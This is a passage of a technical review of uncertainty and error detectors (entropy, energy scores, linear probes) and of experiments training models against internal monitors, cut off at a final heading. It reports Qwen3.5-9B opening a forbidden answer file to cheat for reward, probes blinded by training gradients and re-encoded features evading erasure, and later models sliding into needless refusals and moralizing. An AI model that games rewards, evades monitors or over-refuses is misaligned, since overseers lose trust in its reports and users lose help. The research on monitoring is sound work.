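In one study, researchers invented 20,000 people and gave each one six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined each attribute; otherwise, the researchers chose it at random. They trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people and kept the rest for tests. At ρ = 0, some error detectors worked well, including perplexity, entropy and linear probes. As ρ rose to 0.9, the detectors' performance fell sharply, and most no longer worked reasonably well. The same happened when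 the researchers continued training an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and someone asks the model about a person who was not in its training data. If surnames carry no information, the best prediction gives each city a probability of 1%, and the entropy is 4.6 nats. At ρ = 0.9, the best prediction gives the surname's usual city a probability of 90.1%, and the entropy is 0.78 nats. The model is right about nine times in ten, but it gives the same answer with the same entropy for people with that surname who were born elsewhere, so entropy cannot pick out the errors.

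Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose, and models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that a learner that generalizes well will rely on such correlations. A learner that only memorized its examples would be easy to monitor because it would have no confidence on new inputs, but it would also be nearly useless on them.

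To look for the effect in larger models, the researchers used short factual questions and measured how often the names in each question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the names in the model's answer. Models were more confident and consistent when this overlap was high, even when their answers were wrong. On the fifth of questions with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than guessing for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Overlap is only a proxy for a misleading correlation, and the groups of questions may have differed in other ways. The experiment with invented people is stronger evidence because it varied the correlation directly. There, ordinary training produced wrong answers with normal readings, even though the training objective included none of the metrics.

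### What energy adds to entropy

The energy score comes from the denominator of softmax. If that denominator is

Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

then pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Z, and at a temperature of 1 the energy is E = −log Z. Taking the logarithm of pᵢ gives

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Z = zᵢ + E

so each logit is zᵢ = log pᵢ − E. The logits therefore contain the probabilities and one additional number, the energy. Softmax discards that number, and entropy depends only on what remains.

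Entropy depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level, so the logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) from the earlier example have the same entropy but energies of −2.41 and −7.41.

The same equation explains why a classifier's top probability can be a poor sign of unfamiliar input. The logarithm of that probability is the largest logit plus the energy. On familiar inputs the largest logit tends to be higher and the energy lower, so the two changes partly cancel. Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. A threshold on top probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones. The equivalent energy threshold accepted 33% of the unfamiliar images. Average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919.

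Sources differ on the sign of the energy score. With the formula used here, unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher energy. Liu and colleagues use the same formula but compare −E with their threshold, so familiar inputs get the higher value. *On-site Noise Exposure technique for noise-robust machine fault classification* (2023) calls −E the "energy score". An engineer who copies an alarm rule from one source and a formula from another could flag the most familiar inputs.

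A more serious problem is that ordinary training does not fix the level of the energy. The usual loss, −log pᵢ for the correct class i, depends only on the predicted probabilities. If an engineer adds 5 to every bias in a classifier's last layer, no prediction changes, but every energy falls by 5. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image has an energy of −11.19 and an unfamiliar one has −7.11. The change would lower the unfamiliar image's energy to −12.11, below the familiar image's original value. A threshold of −9 would catch the unfamiliar image before the change but miss it afterward. Further training could cause a similar drift, so a threshold needs recalibration even if the model's answers stay the same.

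### Energy scores for language models

Semantic entropy is a popular way to detect hallucinations. It samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, which suggests a reliable answer. But models often repeat the same mistake. About 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers to a set of Chinese factual questions were wrong.

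Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, keep the grouping but replace the probabilities with logits. Their score for a token is minus the logit of the token the model chose. This differs from the energy defined above, which sums over the whole vocabulary, but the two are closely related. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

−zᵢ = −log pᵢ + E

so the score is the energy plus a penalty for choosing an unlikely token. They average it over the tokens of each answer, add up the averages for answers with the same meaning, and divide by the number of samples. The table shows how well both methods separated correct from incorrect answers, measured by AUROC:

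| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B | Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B | English | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

When answers are unanimous, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Scores based on the logits reach 0.59 to 0.67 on these answers, so the logits contain some information about errors, but this would still leave many confident mistakes undetected. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies, because the training loss does not fix their scale. They attribute the useful signal to side effects of how developers initialize and regularize networks, so a different training method could weaken it.

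*Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the energy formula to detect responses that break the developer's instructions because the user asked for something incompatible. For example, the developer may require JSON, a structured data format, while the user asks for plain prose. A small network takes the final-layer activation at the last token and the average final-layer activation over the response, and outputs two numbers, a and b. The energy formula then gives the score −log(eᵃ + eᵇ).

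This is a probe rather than a general health metric, because the researchers train the small network on labeled examples. For each pair of a compliant response c and a violating response v, the training loss is

max(0, 1 + E(c) − E(v))

The loss is zero once the violating response's energy is at least 1 higher than the compliant one's. If the compliant response has an energy of −4 and the violating one −3.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the energies further apart without changing the language model itself.

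They tested the detector on five language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. A threshold that caught 95% of violations also flagged 2.7% to 35.1% of compliant responses on the kinds of conflict it had trained on, and 10.3% to 45.0% on new kinds. For each model, these rates were the lowest of the six methods compared. The area under the precision-recall curve was at least 99.1% on familiar conflicts and between 87.1% and 97.7% on new ones. This measure, which is different from AUROC, summarizes what share of alarms are real at each level of detection. For Llama-2-7B, the reported gain of 30 points on familiar conflicts is relative to the average of the other methods, and the gain over the best of them was 20 points.

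These results depend on the set-up. Changing the required energy gap from 1 to 1.5 lowered the area under the curve for Llama-2-7B from 99.7% to 79.3%. In the training examples that Ma and colleagues list, normal conversations have no user instruction, so the detector may succeed partly by recognizing that a second instruction is present. All the familiar conflicts concern rules that a program can check, such as language, length and format. Ma and colleagues expect that the detector may need recalibration for substantially different models or tasks.

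### Training on the energy score

Energy can also be part of a classifier's own training objective. The method from Liu and colleagues adds two penalties to the usual loss. A familiar image x contributes

max(0, E(x) − m_in)²

and an unfamiliar one contributes

max(0, m_out − E(x))²

where m_in and m_out are the two energy levels, or margins. Suppose they are −8 and −3. A familiar image at −6 then adds a penalty of 4, and so does an unfamiliar one at −5. Once a familiar image is below −8 or an unfamiliar one above −3, its penalty is zero. This training requires examples of unfamiliar images, and Liu and colleagues took theirs from a large collection gathered from the web. In their test on small photographs, it reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed the threshold from 33% to 3.3%.

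Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, applied the method to a network that identifies diseases in photographs of apple leaves. The unfamiliar training images were 1,600 photographs of other subjects. Shah then tested the network on cars, textures and flowers from separate datasets:

| Test | Energy score before training on it | Energy score after |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, cars | 0.516 | 0.938 |
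| AUROC, textures | 0.777 | 0.942 |
| AUROC, flowers | 0.404 | 0.952 |
| Accuracy on leaf diseases | 0.934 | 0.923 |

The score had been no better than guessing on cars and flowers. Training made it useful but lowered accuracy by about one point. In one example after training, a diseased leaf had an energy of −9.4 and a flower −1.4. Before training, the distance from an image's activation to its nearest neighbors among the training leaves already separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81, so the original network contained information about unfamiliar images that its energy score did not reflect. Training also changed the network's internal activations, raising this AUROC to 0.98.

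After this training, a low energy on the training images mainly shows that the penalty worked. On new images, it is evidence that the network treats them more like the training leaves than like the chosen outliers, but how far that evidence extends has to be tested. Flowers were absent from Shah's training images, so the result on them is a real success, though an incomplete one, since the false positive rate was 21% at a true positive rate of 95%.

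A low energy also does not mean the answer is right. The energy sums over all the classes, so it stays the same if the scores for "rust" and "scab" trade places, just as it did when the refusal example's logits changed order. Only the ordinary classification loss rewards the network for identifying the correct disease. The trained network had a balanced accuracy of 92.3%, and the energy penalty does not require the leaves it misidentified to have unusual energies.

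Shah got better results than with energy by using the same 1,600 outliers to train a network with a sixth class for images that were not apple leaves. The network's AUROC was at least 0.999 on all three tests, and its accuracy was 0.944. Shah treats this result as an approximate upper limit because the method requires developers to plan for unfamiliar images from the beginning.

### Accuracy under pressure

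Most of these experiments measure passive accuracy, meaning how well a score tracks errors that arise without any attempt to influence it. They do not show how well the score would work after optimization against the classifier or the detector. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tests the standard energy score on four image classifiers. The score's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.92 on ordinary unfamiliar images, and between 0.55 and 0.70 on familiar images with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. The changes did not target the energy score, so attacking the classifier alone was enough to make the detector much less useful.

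Fine-tuning can also degrade language-model detectors of this kind. In *CORVUS*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this by fine-tuning less than 0.5% of the parameters in four open models while holding the answer text fixed. This is the converse of the customer-service dashboard problem, because the internal readings moved while the text stayed the same. To show that behavior can change while the readings stay steady, experiments have to match the readings and then compare what the models do.

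## An image classifier whose averages match while information remains

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ran an experiment of this kind on an image classifier. They made the average activation the same for images with land backgrounds as for images with water backgrounds, then tested whether probes could still tell the backgrounds apart.

### Birds on land and water

The classifier must sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Fel and colleagues placed birds from one image collection on backgrounds from another, with each of the 2,066 training birds on the background that matches its class. A network can therefore get every training label right using only the background. The test images show 256 other birds, each on both backgrounds, so this shortcut fails on half of the test images.

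The network is DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that represents each image as a vector of 384 numbers. Fel and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%.

To stop the classifier from using the background, they estimated a direction for the background in the model's activations. They ran the model on 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and averaged the difference between the two activations. During training, they penalized the classifier if its score changed when the activations moved along this direction. At the last layer, different versions of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

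With three of these versions, the original background probe still had an AUROC near 1.0. A team that monitored only this probe would have seen almost no change, although the classifier had largely stopped relying on the background. The probe only measures whether the activation contains information about the background, which it can do even when the classifier's answer doesn't depend on that information.

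Fel and colleagues also tried freezing DINOv2 and training only the small network that turns its activations into an answer. This kept each image's activation the same, along with the activation norm, log-volume and effective rank. Worst-group accuracy still rose above 94%. No metric computed from DINOv2's activations alone could have changed in response to this improvement, though entropy and energy could have, because they depend on the final scores.

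### Making the averages equal

Fel and colleagues compared their penalties with LEACE, which removes a concept by editing the activations directly. The paper that introduced it, *LEACE* (2023), proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

One half of the proof starts from the score w·x + b that a linear classifier gives an activation x. A group with mean μ has the average score w·μ + b, so two groups with the same mean have the same average score for every w and b. For the usual loss functions, replacing each score with its group's average never increases the expected loss. When the averages are equal, this replacement gives every activation the same score, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess.

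To equalize the group means, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction along which the means differ, and then reverses the rescaling. With two groups, this removes at most one direction.

Equal means are a much stricter requirement than a steady average on a dashboard, because all 384 entries of the mean must match. But LEACE does not equalize the 384 · 385 / 2 = 73,920 separate entries in the covariance matrix of these activations.

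Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 while the whole network continued to train. They then looked for the background with monitors at five levels, each of which may differ more from the original probe than the one before:

| Level | Monitor | AUROC for the background after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| 2 | Linear probe refitted at the same layer | 0.59 |
| 3 | Nonlinear probe refitted at the same layer | above 0.98 |
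| 4 | Probe at a different layer of the same network | linear probes recover within two layers |
| 5 | Separate model that examines the input or output | – |

At layer 9, the nonlinear probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, though someone using only linear probes would conclude that it was almost gone. Two layers later, linear probes could detect it again. A level 5 monitor could recognize a lake in the photograph, but that would not establish whether the classifier's activations contain information about it.

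The penalties did better than LEACE at this layer. They reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.9% to 93.8% and kept the original probe's AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0.

### Same mean, different covariance

Suppose activations have only two entries, and each background produces two activations equally often:

| Background | Activations | Mean | Variance of each entry | Covariance of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
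| Land | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Water | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | −1 |

All four activations also have the same norm, √2. Before adding its constant term, a linear probe gives the two land activations opposite scores, and likewise the two water activations. Its AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5 for any weights. But the product of an activation's two entries is 1 for land and −1 for water, which separates the backgrounds perfectly.

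A network can do much the same without an explicit multiplication. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so two such units can compute

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) = |x + y|

This is 2 for both land activations and 0 for both water activations, so a linear probe on the next layer can separate them. Fel and colleagues use the same idea to explain why linear probes recovered after layer 9. At that layer, the activations for land and water had equal means but covariances with different orientations. A nonlinear probe using only the two directions in which the activations varied most already reached an AUROC of 0.842.

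### Why the linear probes did not score exactly 0.5

AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.59 can be consistent with the proof that linear classifiers can't beat a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, LEACE equalizes the means on the data used to fit it, and they may differ slightly on new data. Second, AUROC compares pairs of scores rather than averages, so it can differ from 0.5 even when the means are equal.

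An example from *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) illustrates the second reason. If we leave out a little noise, one entry of the activation is −0.5 for three quarters of class A and 1.5 for the rest. For class B, it is 0.5 for three quarters and −1.5 for the rest. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75. But a random member of class A has the higher value in only 7 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.44. (That this equals the result for DINOv2 is a coincidence.)

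In this example even the covariances match. The classes still differ in their third moment, the average of the cubed value, which is 0.75 for class A and −0.75 for class B. So equalizing both means and covariances would not remove all information either.

### Equal overall, different within each group

Means can also match for the whole population while differing within every part of it. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays that hospitals might share so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The images can also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a common treatment for it. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, compared with 20% of those without one, and one entry of the activation has these averages:

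| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube | 4 | −6 | 0.8 · 4 + 0.2 · (−6) = 2 |
| No chest tube | 10 | 0 | 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 0 = 2 |

The overall means are equal, as LEACE requires. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the value averages 6 lower for those with a tube, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can look for the tube with a linear probe.

He and colleagues prove that when the two labels are associated, no edit can equalize the means both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping linear information about the diagnosis. After applying LEACE, they could still detect chest tubes among real patients with the same diagnosis. They found similar leftover information in all four vision models they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes.

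### Three things that can happen to the information

Fel and colleagues distinguish three reasons why the original probe can stop detecting the background: the information has moved to a new direction, disappeared, or remained in higher-order statistics such as covariances.

When they penalized only the direction they had estimated before training, the classifier stopped responding to that direction, while the background's direction drifted away from it. They re-estimated the direction regularly to follow the drift. When they did this every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. The classifier's reliance on the background grew back between updates when they re-estimated only every 5,000 steps.

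Information about the background mostly disappeared under a version of the penalty that multiplies two factors and squares the product: how strongly the classifier's score responds to the background direction, and how far the activation extends along it. If these are 0.5 and 4, the penalty is (0.5 · 4)² = 4. Training can bring it to zero by reducing either factor. In the last layer of DINOv2, the average activations for land and water moved closer together within each class of bird, and refitted probes lost accuracy. The loss was only partial in one set of runs, where the AUROC of the refitted probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84. When Fel and colleagues blocked the gradient through the second factor, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training.

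With LEACE at layer 9, information persisted in the covariances, but how much of it came from training is less clear. The original nonlinear probe also kept an AUROC above 0.98, which suggests that much of the information was available in nonlinear form from the start. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the last layer instead, they found no sign of a nonlinear code in the activations entering it. The nonlinear probe's AUROC was never more than 0.004 above the linear probe's. They attribute this to the linear readout after the last layer, which could not use such a code.

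### A toy network under repeated erasure

Fel and colleagues built a small network to find out when information moves and when it becomes nonlinear. The network's correct answer depends on six ordinary features and one unwanted feature. After 10,000 steps of normal training, they removed the direction in the middle of the network that carried the unwanted feature, then continued training for 6,000 steps.

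When they kept removing the same direction, the feature came back almost immediately, and by step 100 a linear probe could recover it completely. Losing the feature raises the network's loss, so the gradient at once pushes the network to write it along another direction that the later layers already use.

In other runs, they looked for the feature's current direction at regular intervals and removed that one instead. The outcome depended on how often they did this. The table gives the probe's R², which is the share of the feature's variation that the probe can predict, and the network's accuracy immediately after another removal:

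| Interval between updates | R² of a linear probe | Accuracy after another removal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | about 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. With frequent updates, the network therefore still used the feature almost fully, although a linear probe could hardly detect it. A nonlinear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.99. With slower updates, the feature returned in linear form, partly along directions that also carried the ordinary features. Removing the returned feature damaged the ordinary ones too, so accuracy fell below 0.652.

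These numbers come from one run per interval. When Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random starting points and slightly different settings, an interval of 20 steps also led to the nonlinear form, within 600 to 800 steps. Very frequent updates favor a nonlinear code, but there is no fixed interval at which the change happens.

The code is roughly the product of the unwanted feature and an ordinary one. Suppose the unwanted feature u and an ordinary feature c are each 1 or −1, and the network stores c and u·c. If u is 1, the possible activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and if u is −1, they are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are the same four points as in the land and water example. A linear probe can't recover u from them, but a later layer can by multiplying u·c by c, which gives u because c² is always 1. In the repeated runs, a smoother version of this product accounted for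 92% to 94% of the code's variation.

The product form develops slowly because the network has to learn both to strengthen it and to read it. The linear form returns much faster, but each update removes it, which gives the product time to grow. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found a similar order in ordinary training, where networks tend to learn from means and covariances before higher-order statistics. Early in training, the networks classified images of one class as another if the researchers had edited the images' low-order statistics to match the other class.

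A nonlinear layer after the removal is essential. When Fel and colleagues took that layer out and updated every 20 steps, accuracy fell to chance because the remaining linear output could not decode the product. A nonlinear probe could recover the unwanted feature with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95 even from an untrained network, which contained a weak form of the code, so recovering information this way does not show that the network uses it. To test whether the network used the feature, Fel and colleagues compared the accuracy after a new removal with the best accuracy possible without the feature.

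### Matching the monitor to the change

Fel and colleagues conclude that each form of re-encoding they studied leaves a signature that a suitable monitor can detect. A refitted linear probe can follow a feature to a new direction. A nonlinear probe can detect a product, and so can a probe placed after the next nonlinear layer, once that layer has turned the product back into linear form. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments on language models, refitted linear probes were enough. But each probe looks for a concept that someone already suspects, such as the background here, so none can replace a general metric.

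Fel and colleagues do not claim their list is complete. A network might combine the unwanted feature with several ordinary features, or spread it over several layers or tokens. Detecting each would probably require another kind of monitor.

Work on stronger erasure methods supports this caution. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, first apply LEACE and remove the main differences between the groups' covariances. They then repeatedly train a new nonlinear probe and edit the activations to weaken whatever it finds. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, derived a version of LEACE that removes all the class information that a quadratic function can use. It slowed learning in simple feedforward networks, but more sophisticated networks learned from higher-order class information that the erasure itself had introduced.

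## Language models rewarded through an internal reading

The bird classifier's photographs were fixed, so training could change only how it processed them. A language model in reinforcement learning writes the text that it then processes, so it can improve its internal score either by writing different text or by processing the same text differently. Fel and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate these possibilities, one on cheating in a number game and one on harmful answers. They also tracked the activation norm in the second experiment, which makes it the most direct evidence so far on whether a general metric can stay normal while a language model's behavior changes.

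### Two ways to lower a score

Let sₜ be the internal score at token t, ρ a function that turns the score into a cost, and ω the average total cost of an answer. Leaving out a discount for later tokens, the gradient of ω is

∇ω = E[Σₜ ρ(sₜ) · ∇log π(y|x)] + E[Σₜ ρ′(sₜ) · ∇sₜ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to prompt x, ρ′ is the slope of ρ, and E is the average over the answers the model samples. The first term changes how likely each answer is. The second changes the score of an answer whose text stays the same.

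Suppose a model writes a harmful answer that scores 4 half of the time and a safe answer that scores 0 the other half. The average score is 2. If training reduces the harmful answer's probability to 10%, the average falls to 0.4. If training instead changes the activations so that the harmful answer scores 0.8, the average also falls to 0.4, but the model still writes that answer half of the time. A dashboard that showed only the average score would look the same in both cases.

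When the score enters only the reward, training uses only the first term. Letting gradients flow through the probe adds the second. Matched rotations generally change a reused probe's score but not the model's outputs. Since log π doesn't change along these rotations, the first term does not push the model to rotate its activations, but the second term can.

Even without the second term, updates can shift the activations as a side effect. Zhou and Tao's coding study combines the two routes in units that are not comparable, so it cannot separate their effects.

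### A forbidden answer file

In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on a version in which the model reads the numbers from a file and submits expressions. The prompt gives a range that contains the target. A second file contains the exact target, but the instructions forbid the model from opening it.

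A correct solution on attempt n earns

r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

and a failure earns nothing. Solving the puzzle on the first attempt therefore pays 1, and solving it on the fourth pays 0.85. Opening the forbidden file makes a quick solution easier, and the task reward contains no penalty for it. The target was also always the lowest number in the range, so the model could earn the full reward without the file by learning that pattern. "Honest solving" in this experiment means only that the model solved the puzzle without opening the file.

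To detect cheating, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations at layer 19. One version was a probe that they fitted to the original model's activations when it made forbidden and permitted file requests. Another was the difference between the average activations on correct and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. The score M of an attempt was the highest value that any of its tokens reached along the direction. They then compared each attempt with the others in its group of 32:

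r′ = r − λ · (M − mean of M) / (standard deviation of M)

The coefficient λ was at most 0.4, so an attempt scoring two standard deviations above its group's mean could lose up to 0.8 in reward. If all 32 scores rose by the same amount, no reward would change. The reward therefore discourages attempts that look more suspicious than the rest of their group, but it does not hold the score at any particular level.

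Ordinary training with GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Penalizing a random direction had no effect on this, but penalizing a meaningful one almost eliminated file-opening within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98 by the end. These are averages over three runs. Discarding file-opening attempts before each update worked in only one run out of three.

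The researchers then tested whether the original probe still worked. They ran the original model's attempts through each trained model and measured the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on forbidden and permitted requests. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the text was the same each time, any fall in accuracy had to come from changed activations.

When gradients flowed through the probe, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. In the other variants, which included a score from a separate frozen model, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Refitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every variant. Training with gradients through the probe had therefore made the original probe nearly useless as a monitor, even though the model also learned to behave well. If the model had started to cheat again later, the original probe would probably have missed it.

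In the gradient version, the refitted probe's direction had a cosine of 0.53 with the original, an angle of about 58 degrees, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 in the other versions. The average activation changed direction much less. Its cosine before and after training was between 0.91 and 0.97 in every version.

As an independent check of the trained models' behavior, Fel and colleagues gave them 512 chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file containing the solution. None of the models had trained on chess. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary Countdown training, it opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The models trained with a penalty on a meaningful direction opened it in at most 0.4%.

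Honest solving on chess rose to between 48% and 60% for models scored on their own activations, and to 71% when the score came from the frozen model. Turning every attempt in which the original model opened the file into an honest solution would have raised the rate to only 56%. So at least in the best case, the model must also have solved puzzles it previously failed.

### Rewards for harmless answers

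The harmfulness experiment builds on Libon and colleagues (2026), who asked in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* whether a probe could serve as the only training signal for safety. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose developers had not trained it to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which other developers had removed the habit of refusing. For each token with probe score s, the training loss included

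max(0, 1 + s)

and gradients flowed through the score into the model. A token at 0.5 costs 1.5, and one at −1 or below costs nothing.

When Libon and colleagues kept the probe fixed, this loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. A judge model's rating of harmfulness, from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 in every case. Training brought the internal score to its target without removing the behavior the score was supposed to measure.

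Updating the probe after every training step worked better. Harmfulness fell substantially, although explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the selected models. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model replied that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were placeholders or broken text, especially from Mistral. New linear probes still detected harmful content with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 measured on the original models.

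Fel and colleagues used the same models and data but turned the internal score into a reward. Their direction was the difference between the average activations on harmful and safe answers. In the main version, they computed the score in a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes each answer the model in training generates, so changes to that model's activations cannot affect the score. A KL penalty toward a reference model limited other changes.

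Each token's penalty also counts the harm that follows it:

Gₜ = sₜ + γsₜ₊₁ + γ²sₜ₊₂ + …

If γ is 0.5 and the last three tokens of an answer score 0, 2 and 4, the first of them receives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. This sum discourages words that lead into harmful content, even if they are harmless themselves. Counting only about the next 1 to 10 tokens worked best. With a horizon of about 100 tokens, the penalty also fell on much of an answer's opening, and the typical harmfulness after training was higher.

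Training lasted 50 updates, with 32 harmful prompts in each. The researchers then selected the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness that kept at least 95% of the model's general abilities and still answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts:

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
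| Mistral, gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from the frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from the frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

Harmfulness also fell on a second set of harmful prompts that played no part in the selection, from 0.73 to 0.01 for Mistral and from 0.72 to 0.03 for Llama. The main drawback was more refusals. On safe prompts that had not influenced the selection, Mistral answered 67% after training on the frozen copy's reward, down from 91%.

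The researchers ran each setting with only one random seed, so small differences in the table mean little. The large reduction in harmfulness is more reliable because it held across a wide range of reward strengths. They varied the strength 24-fold for each model. Every strength they tried within a 16-fold range for Mistral and a 12-fold range for Llama produced a checkpoint that met the selection rule, and harmfulness in those checkpoints never exceeded 0.09.

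### Why the original probe failed

The two methods in the table differ in more than whether gradients pass through the probe or its output serves as a reward, so Fel and colleagues also ran more closely matched comparisons. When gradients flowed through a probe, the original probe's AUROC on fixed text fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they refitted the training probe during training. When they used the same probe only as a reward, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

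In another test, they started with a loss that the frozen copy computed, so the loss affected the model only through its token probabilities. They then added a penalty on the model's own activations, and the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. These comparisons also used one seed each, but like the Countdown results, they suggest that the damage comes mainly from the second term of the gradient.

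After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC for Mistral was 0.30, meaning it tended to score safe answers higher than harmful ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the layer. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in models trained without a penalty on harm. Harmfulness had mostly stayed in linear form, unlike the background information after LEACE, so a linear refit, the second of the five monitoring levels, was enough to recover it.

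A probe can still work after a concept's direction changes. The reward from the frozen copy turned Mistral's average difference between harmful and safe activations by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84. Suppose each activation has two entries and a probe uses only the first. If the average difference changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2), it turns by 50 degrees, but the two groups' averages are still 1 apart on the entry the probe uses.

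### What happened to the activation norms

When the reward came from the frozen copy, Llama's median activation norm for answer tokens at layer 19 stayed within 3% of the original model's. Aparin and Gaintseva found that single-token norms in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have a standard deviation of 12.5% of their mean, so a 3% shift is well within an ordinary tolerance band. A team could detect such a shift by averaging over enough tokens, but an alarm that sensitive might also go off after harmless fine-tuning.

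Fel and colleagues don't state at which update they measured the 3% figure. They plot norms for the 50-update runs and much longer ones, and write that the norms "remain" within that range. If that includes the 50-update run, Llama's norm stayed normal while the model went from complying with harmful requests to almost never doing so, since its harmfulness fell below 0.05 within about 20 updates. The reward did not include the norm, so it did not specifically hold the norm in place. The behavior could change without a noticeable change in the norm. This evidence comes from one run of one model, measured at one layer, and the change in behavior was the one its developers wanted.

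In the run with gradients through the probe, norms rose instead, and some tokens eventually exceeded twice the original model's median. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a norm that large would be roughly eight standard deviations above normal, so an alarm on single-token norms would have gone off easily.

The high norms also distorted the training loss. To keep unusual tokens from dominating, the researchers excluded tokens with norms above twice the median from every training term. The probe no longer corrected these tokens, so the loss could be low because tokens had exceeded the limit rather than because they had become harmless. For the long training run that used gradients, the researchers tracked norms only for tokens below the limit, so the reported values omit the most extreme cases. A team with an alarm for high norms would have had good reason to distrust the probe's improving score.

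Fel and colleagues continued the frozen-copy runs to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. At the end, measured harmfulness was still 0.01, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 and 0.86. But the answers to harmful prompts had become long moralizing passages or repeated refusals. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral began by explaining that it was not a lawyer. Mistral also answered only 40% of safe prompts, and Llama only 58%.

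The harmfulness rating could not reveal this deterioration, because a useless lecture and a sensible refusal are both harmless. Response length would have been a better warning, since answers to harmful prompts had grown to the 256-token limit. Fel and colleagues do not explicitly say whether the 3% figure also applies to update 1,000. If it does, Llama's norms were normal while its text was badly degraded.

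### Is cutting the gradient enough?

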